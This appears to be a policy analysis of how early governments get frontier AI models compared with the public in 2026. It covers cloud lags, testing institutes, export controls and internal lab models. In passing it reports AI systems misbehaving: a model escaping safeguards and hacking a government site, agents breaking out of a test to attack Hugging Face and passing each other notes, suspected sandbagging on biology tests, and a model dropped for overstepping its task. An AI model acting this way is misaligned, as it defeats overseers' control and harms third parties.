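Under an agreement announced in May 2026, Australia and UK AISI work together on evaluation methods and share research findings. Australia can therefore learn cheaply what British testers found, without necessarily having the models itself. The agreement did little to protect Australia from an OpenAI model that got past its safeguards during training and hacked a government health statistics website, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Japan, South Korea and Germany had cyber partnerships with OpenAI by July, though OpenAI did not specify in its list of partners which models each could use.

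The public record on China is much thinner. Since August 2023, companies whose generative AI services could sway public opinion have had to complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. This gives regulators some contact with many services, but a filing doesn't test a model's hacking ability. The rules also don't show that officials try out unreleased models or that ministries get early access to them.

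Chinese developers publish the weights of several strong models, so any government that an American company turns away can run them without anyone's permission. The institute estimated in July that the best recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A government that lost access to American models could therefore switch to ones about half a year behind at hacking, if it was willing to use Chinese models. Lord Tarassenko told the Lords that Britain should not rely on them "for obvious reasons". By the institute's estimate, the open models were also only about as good as closed ones released before Mythos Preview, so they would not have replaced what ENISA was waiting for.

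### Headquarters, alliance or skill?

| Date in 2026 | Government body | Model | Access | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 20 April | UK AISI | Mythos Preview | Tested | AISI |
| 21 April | CISA (US) | Mythos Preview | None | Axios |
| May | European Commission's AI Office | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Shared by OpenAI | The Parliament Magazine |
| Early June | UK AISI | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Tested before release | Westminster Brief |
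| 1 July | ENISA (EU) | Mythos Preview | Invited, but no access yet | MLex |
| 1 September | UK AISI | Mythos 5.1 | None | ITPro |
| By 3 September | UK AISI | GPT-6 Astra | Tested before release | ITPro |
| 12 October | UK AISI | Gemini 4 Argon | Under test | The Indian Express |

The developer's location matters most because it determines which government can cut off the others' access. Washington cut everyone off in June and asked companies to cut off Britain in September. The British institute's expertise and the Commission's coming legal powers did not prevent this. In normal times, though, American agencies were not guaranteed first access even to American companies' models, as CISA found out in April.

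Being an American ally only partly explains which governments get models early. Most EU countries are allies through NATO, yet ENISA was still waiting in July for a model that Britain had tested in April. Being an ally seems to have helped Britain recover its access in October, since Narayan got the decision reversed by talking to the administration. But that may reflect Britain's particular relationship with Washington as much as the effect of alliances in general.

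Skill best explains why Britain had such good access to begin with. Bloomberg calls UK AISI the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful models, and in October the government promised it another £120 million. Developers benefit when expert testers attack their safeguards before criminals do. The minister in the Lords attributed the institute's early access to developers' respect for it. She had an interest in saying so, but companies kept handing over models without any legal duty to, sometimes with the filters off. The Commission's AI Office had less to offer Anthropic in the spring, and ENISA wanted Mythos mainly to defend European systems, which helps Europe more than it helps Anthropic.

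## Which way has the gap run since 2024, and how large is it?

Companies now deliver new models to unclassified government clouds faster than they did in 2024, most clearly with Anthropic's models on Amazon. On classified networks the gap seems to have grown, though the evidence is mainly a lack of announcements. The public record is too thin to show whether American testers get models earlier than they used to. At the present rate of progress, an agency that waits a month or two for a model gives up a modest amount of general ability. The loss can be larger in hacking. One OpenAI model failed every attempt at a simulated attack, and a model that came eight weeks later succeeded in every completed attempt.

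### Five dates compared

The wait for a single model doesn't show what an agency has on an ordinary day, so the table below compares, on five dates, the newest model the public could use with the newest that each part of the US government is known to have had. Numbers in brackets show how many days earlier the government's model was released than the public's.

The table covers only OpenAI and Anthropic because their models appear in the records for every kind of government environment. In late April 2026, the public's newest model was GPT-5.5, released a few days earlier. Anthropic's newest was Claude Opus 4.7, which Amazon had offered since 16 April, according to AWS News Feed's *Claude Opus 4.5 now available in Amazon Bedrock* (2025). On 1 December, the public's newest model was GPT-6.2 Astra, which Microsoft (2026) put on general sale on 17 November. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 to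 the public and Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations on 9 November. Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2* describes them as one model with different safeguards.

| Date | Public | US testers | Selected agencies | Unclassified government cloud | Classified network | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 August 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; from GPT-4 (464) to GPT-4o (38) | GPT-4, for testing only (464) | Fortune; *Frontier AI models reach government faster than ever* |
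| 16 January 2025 | o1 | Unknown | Unknown | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June version (168) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October version (44) | AWS; US AISI and UK AISI |
| 29 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview, reportedly | Mythos Preview at the NSA | GPT-5.1 (162) | GPT-5.2 (134) | Axios; Microsoft |
| 10 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Unknown | Mythos 5 at some; Mythos 5.1 unknown | Claude Fable 5.1 (2) | Unknown; GPT-5.2 or newer (at most 266) | AWS; Microsoft; Slaughter and May |
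| 1 December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Unknown | Mythos 5.2 for vetted cyber teams | Unknown; Fable 5.1 or newer (at most 77) | Unknown; GPT-5.2 or newer (at most 341) | Microsoft; unwire.hk |

The government cloud's gap fell from 162 days in April 2026 to two on 10 September, but the September figure makes the gap look small because new models had just arrived. Fable 5.1 reached GovCloud on 1 September, and GPT-5.6 reached Azure Government on 9 September. If Microsoft added nothing to Azure Government over the summer, developers there went from 294 days behind the public on 8 September to 56 days the next day. The gap widens whenever the public gets a new model and narrows when the government gets one, so measuring it on only five dates can easily give a misleading trend.

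The table's cloud column leaves out two faster routes, GenAI.mil and the FedRAMP version of ChatGPT Enterprise, so the gap between the public and staff who needed only a chatbot was sometimes smaller than the table shows.

In the classified column, the gap runs the other way. Microsoft installed GPT-5.2 on its classified clouds within five weeks of the model's release but hasn't announced a successor there, so a network can fall behind even after a quick delivery. The figures of 266 and 341 days are upper limits, since newer models, including versions of Claude Gov, may have arrived unannounced.

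### What a delay is worth

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures ability by the length of tasks. It estimates how long skilled people need for each task, then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. If that length doubles every four months, or about 122 days, the value of a gap is:

growth in task length = 2^(days ÷ 122)

If the length of task that AI models can handle doubles every 120 days, a model 30 days ahead of the public's best can handle tasks about 1.2 times as long (2^0.25). When the public's best model can handle a ten-hour task, the model 30 days ahead can handle one of about twelve hours.

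The Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* page describes a different measure, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. It estimates how hard each benchmark is as well as how able each model is, so it can compare models that didn't take all the same tests. Only differences between scores matter, because the scale has no meaningful zero. GPT-6 Astra scored 166, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162, according to Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. If the best score rises by 15 points a year:

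points gained = 15 × days ÷ 365

| Gap | Example | Task length, doubling every 122 days | Task length, doubling every 89 days | Index points at 15 a year | Index points at 14 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Longest early access before trusted partners under the June order | 1.2 times | 1.3 times | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 62 days | GPT-5.6 in Azure Government | 1.4 times | 1.6 times | 2.5 | 2.4 |
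| 167 days | Age of GPT-5.1 on 29 April 2026 | 2.6 times | 3.7 times | 6.9 | 6.4 |

GPT-5.1 arrived at most 167 days late, so on this trend the delay could have caused a gap of at most 2.6 times.

The table has two rates for each measure because published estimates of the pace differ. In May 2026, UK AISI put the doubling time for cyber capability at 4.2 months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 89 days for the period since 2024. In March, METR issued a correction that cut some recent models' scores by up to a fifth, which would probably lengthen the 89 days. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and Claude Mythos Preview reached that limit in the spring, so the four-month rate is an extrapolation for the strongest models since then. Epoch AI's trend estimate, with data up to 1 September 2026, is 14 points a year. The choice of rate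 matters little for a 30-day lead but a lot for a 167-day gap.

The testers' lead looks small on either measure. Officials had GPT-5.6 between 13 and about 44 days before the public did, which is equivalent to handling tasks 1.1 to 1.3 times as long, or to scoring 0.5 to 1.8 index points higher.

### Why these averages mislead

The formulas assume smooth progress, but users see it arrive in steps, with each new release. Between 24 November 2025 and 24 July 2026, Amazon began selling five successive versions of Claude Opus, about 60 days apart on average. On the four-month trend, each version would be a 1.4-fold improvement on the last. Officials who saw every version 30 days early would be one version ahead of the public half the time and level with it the other half. Their average advantage would be 1.2-fold, though there may be no day when it is exactly that size. The lead time determines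 how long the advantage lasts, and the size of the release determines how large it is.

A lag of 62 days can likewise cost an agency a whole model generation or almost nothing, depending on when it falls.

The hacking tests show how much models can improve between releases. UK AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with stronger security than its earlier simulations and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol didn't complete the attack in any attempt. GPT-6 Astra, released 56 days after Sol, completed it in all 11 runs that ran to the end, and GPT-6.2 Astra completed it in all 12, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The formula would put the gain over those 56 days at 1.4 times in task length and 2.3 index points.

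An error in the set-up gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the testers intended, so the results may exaggerate how well Astra would do from outside the network. If Sol had the same head start, the error doesn't explain the difference between the models. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also notes that the testers switched off the cyber safeguards, and ordinary customers don't get Astra in that form. A defender in Azure Government who still had Sol in September was therefore less far behind an ordinary customer than these results suggest, but was far behind an attacker who had found a way past Astra's safeguards.

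The next step, from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, took 75 days and looks much smaller on several tests. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes in biology rather than a distinct jump. Irregular's hacking tests found no improvement, according to the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. He suspects that the model recognised some of the biology tests as tests and held back, which would make the flat biology scores misleading, but he offers this only as the best fit to the data. On Zero Energy, the median cost of a successful run fell from $429 to $168. An agency one version behind in late November might therefore have lost little ability but paid two and a half times as much for it.

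Hacking ability has also risen faster than general ability. In about a year, models went from solving none of UK AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles to solving most of them. The same delay in getting a new model therefore matters more to CISA than to an office that answers letters, so a single number for the government's lag will be too small for network defenders and too large for most other staff.

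The formula can misjudge the gap between models from different companies. On 10 September, GovCloud's Fable 5.1 was two days older than Astra, which the formula converts to less than a tenth of a point, but Astra scored two points higher on the index. On the index's software engineering tests, Fable 5.1 was ahead, with Lee reporting 167 for it and 164 for Astra. A federal programmer on GovCloud therefore had a higher-scoring coding model than someone using OpenAI's newest public one.

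Index points also don't measure finished work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own offices, and none, including the two that led its index, met the standard it expects of employees. The newest benchmarks don't help much in measuring government work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GDPx deliberately leaves out government and tests the fields its analysts consider most valuable for frontier models.

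### The cloud lag, and one same-day arrival

The measured waits for Anthropic's models on Amazon have fallen steadily enough to call a trend. They went from 133 days for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to a few weeks for the Opus models and then to none for Fable 5.1.

Other releases make it look like an exception. One week later, on 8 September, AWS made GPT-6 Astra generally available to commercial customers and announced nothing for GovCloud. AWS's documentation from that week lists Oregon as the only region for Astra on Mantle, the engine that Amazon uses for OpenAI's models in GovCloud, so the model probably wasn't available in GovCloud. On 17 November, Microsoft launched GPT-6.2 Astra with three kinds of deployment, none of them in Azure Government, its separate government cloud. One of the three keeps data inside the United States, but it runs in the commercial cloud.

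These are the two clearest tests since the same-day arrival, and OpenAI's flagship missed both. Anthropic's next flagship, Fable 5.2, would be the best test, but it has no confirmed GovCloud arrival date. Mythos 5.2, the less restricted form of the same model, was available there to vetted cyber teams by 1 December, at most 22 days after its launch. That fits the summer's short waits but doesn't show another same-day arrival.

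A model reaches government and the public on the same day only if the developer hands over the finished model early or a single cloud serves everyone, as Google's does. AWSInsider credits Amazon's close partnership with Anthropic for Bedrock having Sonnet 4.5 before other clouds. But partnership alone isn't enough, because Microsoft has worked with OpenAI for longer than Amazon has with Anthropic, and its gap for GPT-5.6 was still 62 days.

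The drop in the number of days governments wait also overstates the improvement, because companies now release models more often. Anthropic released successive Sonnets about four months apart in late 2024 and early 2025, and new Opus models about two months apart in 2026. The old Sonnet in 2024 and GPT-5.6 in 2026 each reached a government cloud just after a successor had started to appear, so customers were still about one release behind even though the wait had halved.

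The cloud lag is shrinking, but unevenly. For Anthropic's models on Amazon, it has fallen from months to days or weeks. For OpenAI's models in government regions, it fell from about three months in the spring to between six and nine weeks in the summer, and Amazon's faster delivery covered only the smaller models. Astra could reverse that improvement if it takes longer than nine weeks to arrive.

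### The testers' lead

The length of American officials' head start has no measurable trend. The 2024 test reports give no reliable figure for it. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it had worked with both the American and British institutes and pointed to its testing of o3, so this work continued after o1. For GPT-5.6 in June 2026, the range of possible head starts is too wide to show whether officials had more or less time than with earlier models.

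Since then, evidence about US testers has become harder to find. The framework for their access was still secret in October, and Congress began asking in August why CAISI, now CAISSI, had stopped publishing its reports on models, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. Outside testers of Fable 5.2 included the AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. CAISSI does not appear in that list or in thezvi's account of GPT-6.2 Astra's cyber evaluators. It may have tested both models without the companies saying so, or it may not have had access to them. The British institute, which had missed Mythos 5.1 in September, was again testing Anthropic's flagship before release in November.

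SecureBio, a private tester, got GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, 22 days before the public, which gives some idea of a typical head start. It sent OpenAI preliminary findings after four days, received an updated version on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before release. With the external filters off, an early variant rarely refused requests in SecureBio's test about evading biological screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused all of them.

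If task length doubles every four months, a 22-day lead amounts to only a 1.1-fold increase, but it was long enough for a tester to find a fault and get it fixed. A longer lead would help testers mainly by giving them time to try more methods, since the model's advantage over the public one would stay the same throughout.

### Access that depends on political decisions

Political decisions have both restricted and expanded government access, without following a trend. On 27 October, eight months after President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, GSA offered those agencies a 40% discount on the company's models. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* (2026) reports that the offer covers all three branches of the federal government and state, local and tribal governments. The Pentagon still designated Anthropic a supply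 chain risk at the time of the offer.

Anthropic says that use of Claude across federal civilian agencies grew about 20-fold in a year. Nobody has verified this independently, and the starting point may have been tiny. If the figure is even roughly right, the February order didn't keep civilian agencies away from Claude for long, though it did change what the Pentagon could use.

The formulas can't convert a ban into days, because its effect depends on what else is available. In September, a Pentagon programmer who could use Astra but not Fable 5.1 would have been three points behind on the software engineering index, or about ten weeks of progress at 15 points a year. If the next OpenAI model had overtaken Anthropic's at coding, the same ban would not have set the programmer back. A programmer limited to GPT-5.4, the model GenAI.mil had at the end of August, would have been much further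 behind, partly because of the ban and partly because of the ordinary delay.

Bans can also take away access that an agency already has, as the June export controls did to parts of the NSA. Improving cloud installation or security approval would not have prevented that loss.

GSA's new terms could create another gap, unrelated to approval. Its old deal with Anthropic cost $1 per user, while the new one charges for usage, as FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* explains. OpenAI switched to similar pricing a month earlier. On Microsoft's commercial price list, GPT-6.2 Astra costs four times as much per token as GPT-6.2 Sol. An agency paying by the token therefore has a good reason to send routine work to the cheaper model, even when its approved cloud has the newest one.

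## Does official access hide stronger AI than the public sees?

Governments probably don't have AI far stronger than the public's. AI companies' internal models are usually two to four months ahead of the ones they sell, and agencies get part of that lead when a company gives them early access. The main exception is hacking, where selected agencies and firms can use abilities that the companies may never offer to everyone.

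### The case against a large secret lead

American agencies get their frontier models from companies, and no public evidence shows an agency training its own. If that is the whole story, an agency can be ahead of the public only by as much as its suppliers are, plus whatever it gains by altering the model or running it differently:

agency's lead over the public ≤ company's lead over the public + gains from tuning, fewer safeguards and extra computing

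The argument depends on no government having secretly built a frontier model. A commenter in *Does the USG have access to smarter models than the labs*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, thinks the chance that one has is very small, because a government could not spend a trillion dollars, build giant data centres or hire the necessary people without anyone noticing. The commenter adds that agencies might be ahead in narrow military uses or have less restricted versions of company models.

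This is an inference made without inside knowledge, and the trillion-dollar figure overstates the obstacle to secrecy. Training a single frontier model cost close to $1 billion in the summer of 2025, according to *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025). American intelligence agencies spend tens of billions of dollars a year, so they could hide an expense of that size.

The chips and people for a secret project are harder to hide. The project would need tens of thousands of advanced chips from a handful of suppliers, a site with as much power as a small city, and several hundred researchers, most of whom now work for a few companies that pay far more than the government. An agency could borrow a company's engineers, but the company would then know how the model worked and could build its own.

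Public computing projects may let governments train strong models themselves. In October 2025 the Energy Department announced Solstice, a machine with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips that Nvidia and Oracle would build at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. A month later President Trump ordered the department to train scientific models on federal data as part of the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up research with AI. xAI's first large data centre in Memphis opened in 2024 with about as many chips as Solstice would have, though of an older type. If the government finished Solstice and gave it to one team for a few months, that team could probably train a model that would have been near the frontier in early 2025.

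That would still leave the government well behind the companies, which have larger machines and have kept improving their methods. The department also announced the project openly and intends it for science. Amazon's planned $50 billion of AI infrastructure for government customers is bigger, but Amazon would own the machines, and agencies would mostly use them to run models that companies have already trained.

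The Pentagon may be moving towards training models itself. In April, Fortune (2026) mentioned a report that the department was discussing training language models on classified data. This could mean building a model from scratch, but it more likely means further training a company's model, which costs far less. Further training would add knowledge of classified subjects, but the government would still depend on its suppliers.

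### How far ahead are the companies?

AI companies always have a better model than the one they sell, because engineers spend weeks after training teaching a new model to refuse harmful requests, making it cheaper to run and improving it on common tasks. *Under the Radar*, by the America First Policy Institute, put these internal models about two months ahead of the public ones in early 2026. The institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, wants the government to have access to them and did not explain how it reached the figure, so cases with known dates are a better guide.

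OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 and its test scores in December 2024, but the public couldn't use the model until its release four months later.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and released Fable 5 on 9 June, 63 days later. Fable 5 was a restricted form of the newer Mythos 5, weaker in hacking, biology and AI research, as the America First Policy Institute notes. For ordinary work, the public waited an estimated nine weeks for a model about as good as Mythos Preview, but Fable 5 did not match it in hacking. The export controls cut off public access to Fable 5 three days after its release. Access returned around 1 July, 85 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

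OpenAI's internal mathematics model is a more striking case. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, presented the model's proof that the standard equations for fluid motion can break down in a finite time. Mathematicians had tried to settle the question, which carries a $1 million prize, for about 90 years. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company launched the effort after hearing rumours on 1 September that others had solved two of the prize problems, and its agents finished on 5 September. OpenAI therefore had a "step change" over its older models before its new public flagship, GPT-6 Astra, began rolling out on 3 September.

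OpenAI also published a chart comparing the two models on a selection of open problems. The internal model solved up to about 48%, nearly three times Astra's best result, according to Yicai's *OpenAI内部模型88小时暴力攻克千禧年数学难题* (2026). OpenAI chose the problems and ran the test. A score can triple on problems the older model is only starting to solve, so the internal model was not necessarily three times as good at anything else.

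Computing power explains part of the result. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery* that roughly 10,000 agents worked in parallel. If they all ran for the full 88 hours, that would be about a century of continuous work by one agent. But OpenAI's later results took much less computing. The average one used about as much as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to the company's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* of 6 October.

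The quality of those later results is uncertain. OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Independent mathematicians had not checked many of them, and OpenAI accepts that some proofs may contain errors. The Navier–Stokes proof is better supported because OpenAI published a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

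Experts with released models were not far behind. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, had spent almost a year on related problems when they had a breakthrough on 15 August. According to Willison, they extensively used Claude and OpenAI's coding tool, which they ran mainly with GPT-5.6 Sol. Alpöge may have had better versions of Claude than the public did, but Sol had been publicly available since July.

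On 6 October OpenAI said it was working to release the internal model. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, but nobody outside the company has established whether this is the model that did the mathematics. If it is, OpenAI's lead over its customers, counted from 1 September, was at least 77 days; otherwise, the lead had passed 90 days by the start of December and was still growing.

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but dropped the plan in late September because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised task, as Parks (2026) reported in *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*. GPT-6.2 took its place about seven weeks later. An agent that exceeds its instructions would be dangerous on a military network, so government agencies would not obviously have benefited from access to the model.

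| Model | Company disclosed it | Public got it or a replacement | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | December 2024 | April 2025 | about 4 months | America First Policy Institute |
| Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 9 June 2026 (Fable 5) | 63 days | Axios |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | 8 September 2026, in use by 1 September | 17 November 2026 at the earliest | at least 77 days | Willison; Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) |
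| GPT-6.1 Astra | late September 2026 | 17 November 2026 (GPT-6.2 Astra) | about 7 weeks | Bloomberg |

Most of these gaps are underestimates because they start when the company disclosed a model, after its staff had begun using it. Anthropic's engineers had Mythos Preview before 7 April, and OpenAI's had the mathematics model before they used it on fluid dynamics. Adding a few weeks to each gap would make two to four months a cautious estimate. On the four-month doubling trend, a model that far ahead could complete tasks about 1.4 to 2 times as long.

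Pauses can widen or narrow the gap between a company's internal models and the ones its customers can use. The gap grows if the company delays a release while it keeps training, but not if it stops training. According to Bloomberg, OpenAI briefly stopped training its most capable systems this autumn and resumed after cutting off their internet access.

Competition limits how long a lead can last. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points on its capabilities index. Adding the lead that companies' internal models have over their public releases suggests that an internal model is perhaps six to eight months ahead of anything the public can download. To stay years ahead, an agency would need something that no rival company could reproduce in that time.

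### Do agencies see the companies' best models?

Agencies don't seem to see everything the companies have. The June order covers models that a developer plans to release to others, so a model meant only for the company's own staff could fall outside it. The America First Policy Institute calls this the "undisclosed-models loophole". Even the order's early consultations may not give officials a model to run.

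The rules that followed in August may have narrowed what officials see. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites reports that the administration told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. By then, a company's staff may have worked with the model for months and begun training the next one.

The June export controls had the same weakness. A reported copy of the Commerce Department's letter named Mythos 5 and Fable 5 but no successor. According to reports cited by the America First Policy Institute, Anthropic finished training a successor to Mythos in late June, and the controls did not cover it. Anthropic's foreign employees may therefore have lost access to the named models while keeping access to a better one that officials had not heard of. The institute adds that Safe Superintelligence, a company started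 by an OpenAI co-founder, has never released a model, and it thinks the government knows nothing about the company's work.

As an outside body, the institute might not know about a classified arrangement. But if agencies routinely had access to the companies' internal models, a think tank friendly to the administration would have little reason to campaign for that access. Delaney and Acharya, who study AI policy, made the same complaint a year earlier, writing that policymakers were "flying blind" about systems inside the companies.

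The public sometimes learns about these systems by accident. In July, OpenAI agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. According to Nolan, an unreleased model was partly responsible. OpenAI's researchers later traced the behaviour to early May, when agents testing an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another.

OpenAI's safety document also hints at stronger internal models. It calls GPT-6.2 Astra the "first model we are deploying externally" to reach the High level for improving AI systems, as quoted by thezvi. The word "externally" leaves open the possibility that an internal model reached that level earlier. The mathematics model is an obvious candidate, though OpenAI has not published a rating for it.

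So most of the capability the public doesn't see is probably inside the laboratories. Officials get access to some of it for a few weeks before each release, and a small number of them may keep versions with fewer safeguards for longer.

### What agencies can add to a company's model

Removing safeguards makes the largest difference. On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI says the model helped write working attacks on 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers. The public version of Astra declines such requests.

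In cybersecurity, measuring the gap between official and public access in months understates it, because the public may never get GPT-6 Cyber. But OpenAI announced the model, and both agencies and private security firms can apply for it. An agency can still hide how it uses the model. OpenAI reported 304 critical Linux flaws to the system's maintainers so that they could fix them, while an intelligence agency might prefer to keep such flaws secret.

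Secret data can make up for an older model, but agencies were slow to use it this way. Fortune reported that the GPT-4 Microsoft installed for American intelligence in 2024 could read files but not learn from them, to keep secrets out of the model, and that about 10,000 people could in theory use it. Training on secret data, which the Pentagon was reportedly discussing, would reverse that policy.

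Intelligence agencies also have good reasons to limit what a model knows. They give each analyst only the secrets that person needs, so that one spy or careless colleague cannot expose everything. If an assistant has read all the files, "compartmentalization goes out the window", Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs an AI infrastructure company, told Fortune. If agencies instead give each team a model with only its own files, they lose much of the benefit of combining them.

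Of the gains from official access, extra computing is the hardest for outsiders to estimate. OpenAI used 10,000 agents to get a proof in under four days that a single subscriber would have been unlikely to get. An agency could similarly use thousands of copies of a public model to search a foreign government's software for flaws, without telling anyone. Government cloud regions have sometimes been short of capacity, and an air-gapped network can use only the chips already on it, but these limits matter less to the NSA if it uses Mythos through a company's servers.

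The extra abilities could therefore be large in hacking and in analysing intelligence, and small elsewhere.

### The case for a larger hidden lead

People who suspect a large secret lead can point out that the public would see much the same evidence whether or not one exists. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned developers that they may not know beforehand whether their models will cross the NSA's threshold, because it is classified. Stan (2026) reported in September, in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, that the administration showed the finished framework only to selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers.

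Officials may also have tested models that the public will never see, since CAISI has evaluated unreleased models and some models are never released. If CAISI examined GPT-6.1 Astra, officials know what it could do, while customers can only infer it from GPT-6.2.

During a review, the government might have better access to a model than the company's own employees. Submitted models are to stay in high-security environments, and "employees would be limited from accessing models", according to an Axios report that Nolan quotes. If officials enforce this strictly, then for up to 30 days a model could have more users in government than at the company that made it. This would briefly put agencies ahead of their supplier in access to that model, though the company could still train the next one.

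Companies also have reasons to keep models private. A model that speeds up AI research is worth more to its developer if competitors can't buy it. Delaney and Acharya expect this incentive to grow as models get better at research, and think some important systems may never be released. Google already had an internal coding assistant, trained on its own data, that it did not sell. A defence contract or a secrecy order would give a company another reason to withhold a model.

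Together, these points make the following scenario plausible. A company could train a model that turns out to be extraordinarily good at breaking into networks and tell the NSA, which asks to use it and asks the company to keep it secret. The company might agree because it wants the government's goodwill, then release a weaker version to the public a year later under a new name. The cases in the table can't rule this out, because they include only models that became known.

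Hiding stronger AI from the public would be hard because many people would have to stay silent for a long time. Reporters learned within two weeks that the NSA was using Mythos. Gizmodo reported that Mythos had become public even before Anthropic announced it, because the company had left its content management system accessible without a password.

Companies also gain from disclosing their strongest models. Gizmodo observed that Anthropic would like potential investors to hear about a frightening secret model before it sells shares to the public. OpenAI announced its proof three days after the agents found it, even though the announcement revealed to rivals how strong its next model was. A developer that kept its best work secret for a year would lose customers, staff and funding to competitors that didn't.

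A secret model also wouldn't stay ahead of public ones for long unless other companies delayed their releases too. In June and July the government showed that it could influence when individual American companies released their models. If it persuaded all of them to hold back their best models while agencies kept using them, the gap could grow well beyond four months. Chinese developers of open models wouldn't face the same pressure, so even then the lead would shrink as they caught up.

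### The cryptography precedent

People who believe governments have a secret lead in AI often point to cryptography, where governments have been years ahead of the public. In the early 1970s IBM designed a cipher, with advice from the NSA, that the US government adopted in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). IBM shortened the key, the secret number that unlocks a message, to 56 bits, and a Senate committee found in 1978 that the NSA had convinced the company this was enough. Critics suspected that the NSA wanted a cipher it could break by trying every key.

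The NSA also took an interest in the cipher's substitution tables, which scramble the data at each step, and many outsiders feared that it had planted a weakness in them. But in 1990 the Israeli researchers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a method that finds a key by tracking how small changes in a message alter its encrypted form, and DES turned out to resist it unusually well. Four years later Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, explained that his team had known of the method in 1974 and had built the tables to withstand it. The NSA knew about it too, and IBM kept quiet after talking to the agency.

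British government researchers had a similar head start. At GCHQ, the electronic-intelligence agency, James Ellis worked out in 1970 that two people could communicate secretly without first sharing a key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical form in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974. Academics in the United States published equivalent methods in 1976 and 1977, and these now protect online payments around the world. GCHQ did not reveal its part until 1997.

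These cases show that an agency can be ahead for years without anyone outside noticing. DES also supports suspicion of companies, since IBM had a commercial product and still kept an important discovery secret for about two decades, partly at the NSA's request.

The state was ahead in cryptography because it did the research itself. A commenter on *Does the USG have access to smarter models than the labs* says the NSA had by far the most resources, first pick of the talent and a large head start, and could arrange for outsiders to disclose their inventions to it. Few universities or companies studied codes seriously, so nobody was close behind. In AI, several competing companies do the leading research, and thousands of their employees know what the best internal models can do.

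The physical requirements are also different. Cocks needed a mathematical idea and a piece of paper, and one person can keep an idea secret. An AI researcher at the NSA might have a brilliant idea about training, but it would be of no use until they had used it to train a model on a very large number of chips.

A buyer's advantage also depends on its seller. GCHQ could use Cocks's method without asking anyone, though it made little use of it because the computers of the time were too slow. The NSA, by contrast, lost access to Mythos 5 in June when Anthropic switched it off. An agency that buys a model can be ahead of other customers, but the seller usually knows at least as much about the model as the agency does.

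An agency that uses a company's model to discover a new way to break a cipher or a phone would own that discovery and could hide it, as IBM and the NSA hid differential cryptanalysis. In the coming years, a hidden lead is more likely to come from secret results obtained with commercial models than from secret models.

### What would change the answer

The old models that ordinary agency staff use don't show whether the government has stronger AI than the public sees. In April 2026, the NSA had Mythos Preview while the newest OpenAI model in Azure Government was five months old. Only a few specialists had the best access, and nobody could have guessed what they had from the chatbot on an Air Force clerk's computer. An agency with a secret model would probably keep it from ordinary staff because wide use makes leaks more likely, so we would expect those staff to have older models whether or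 not a secret one existed.

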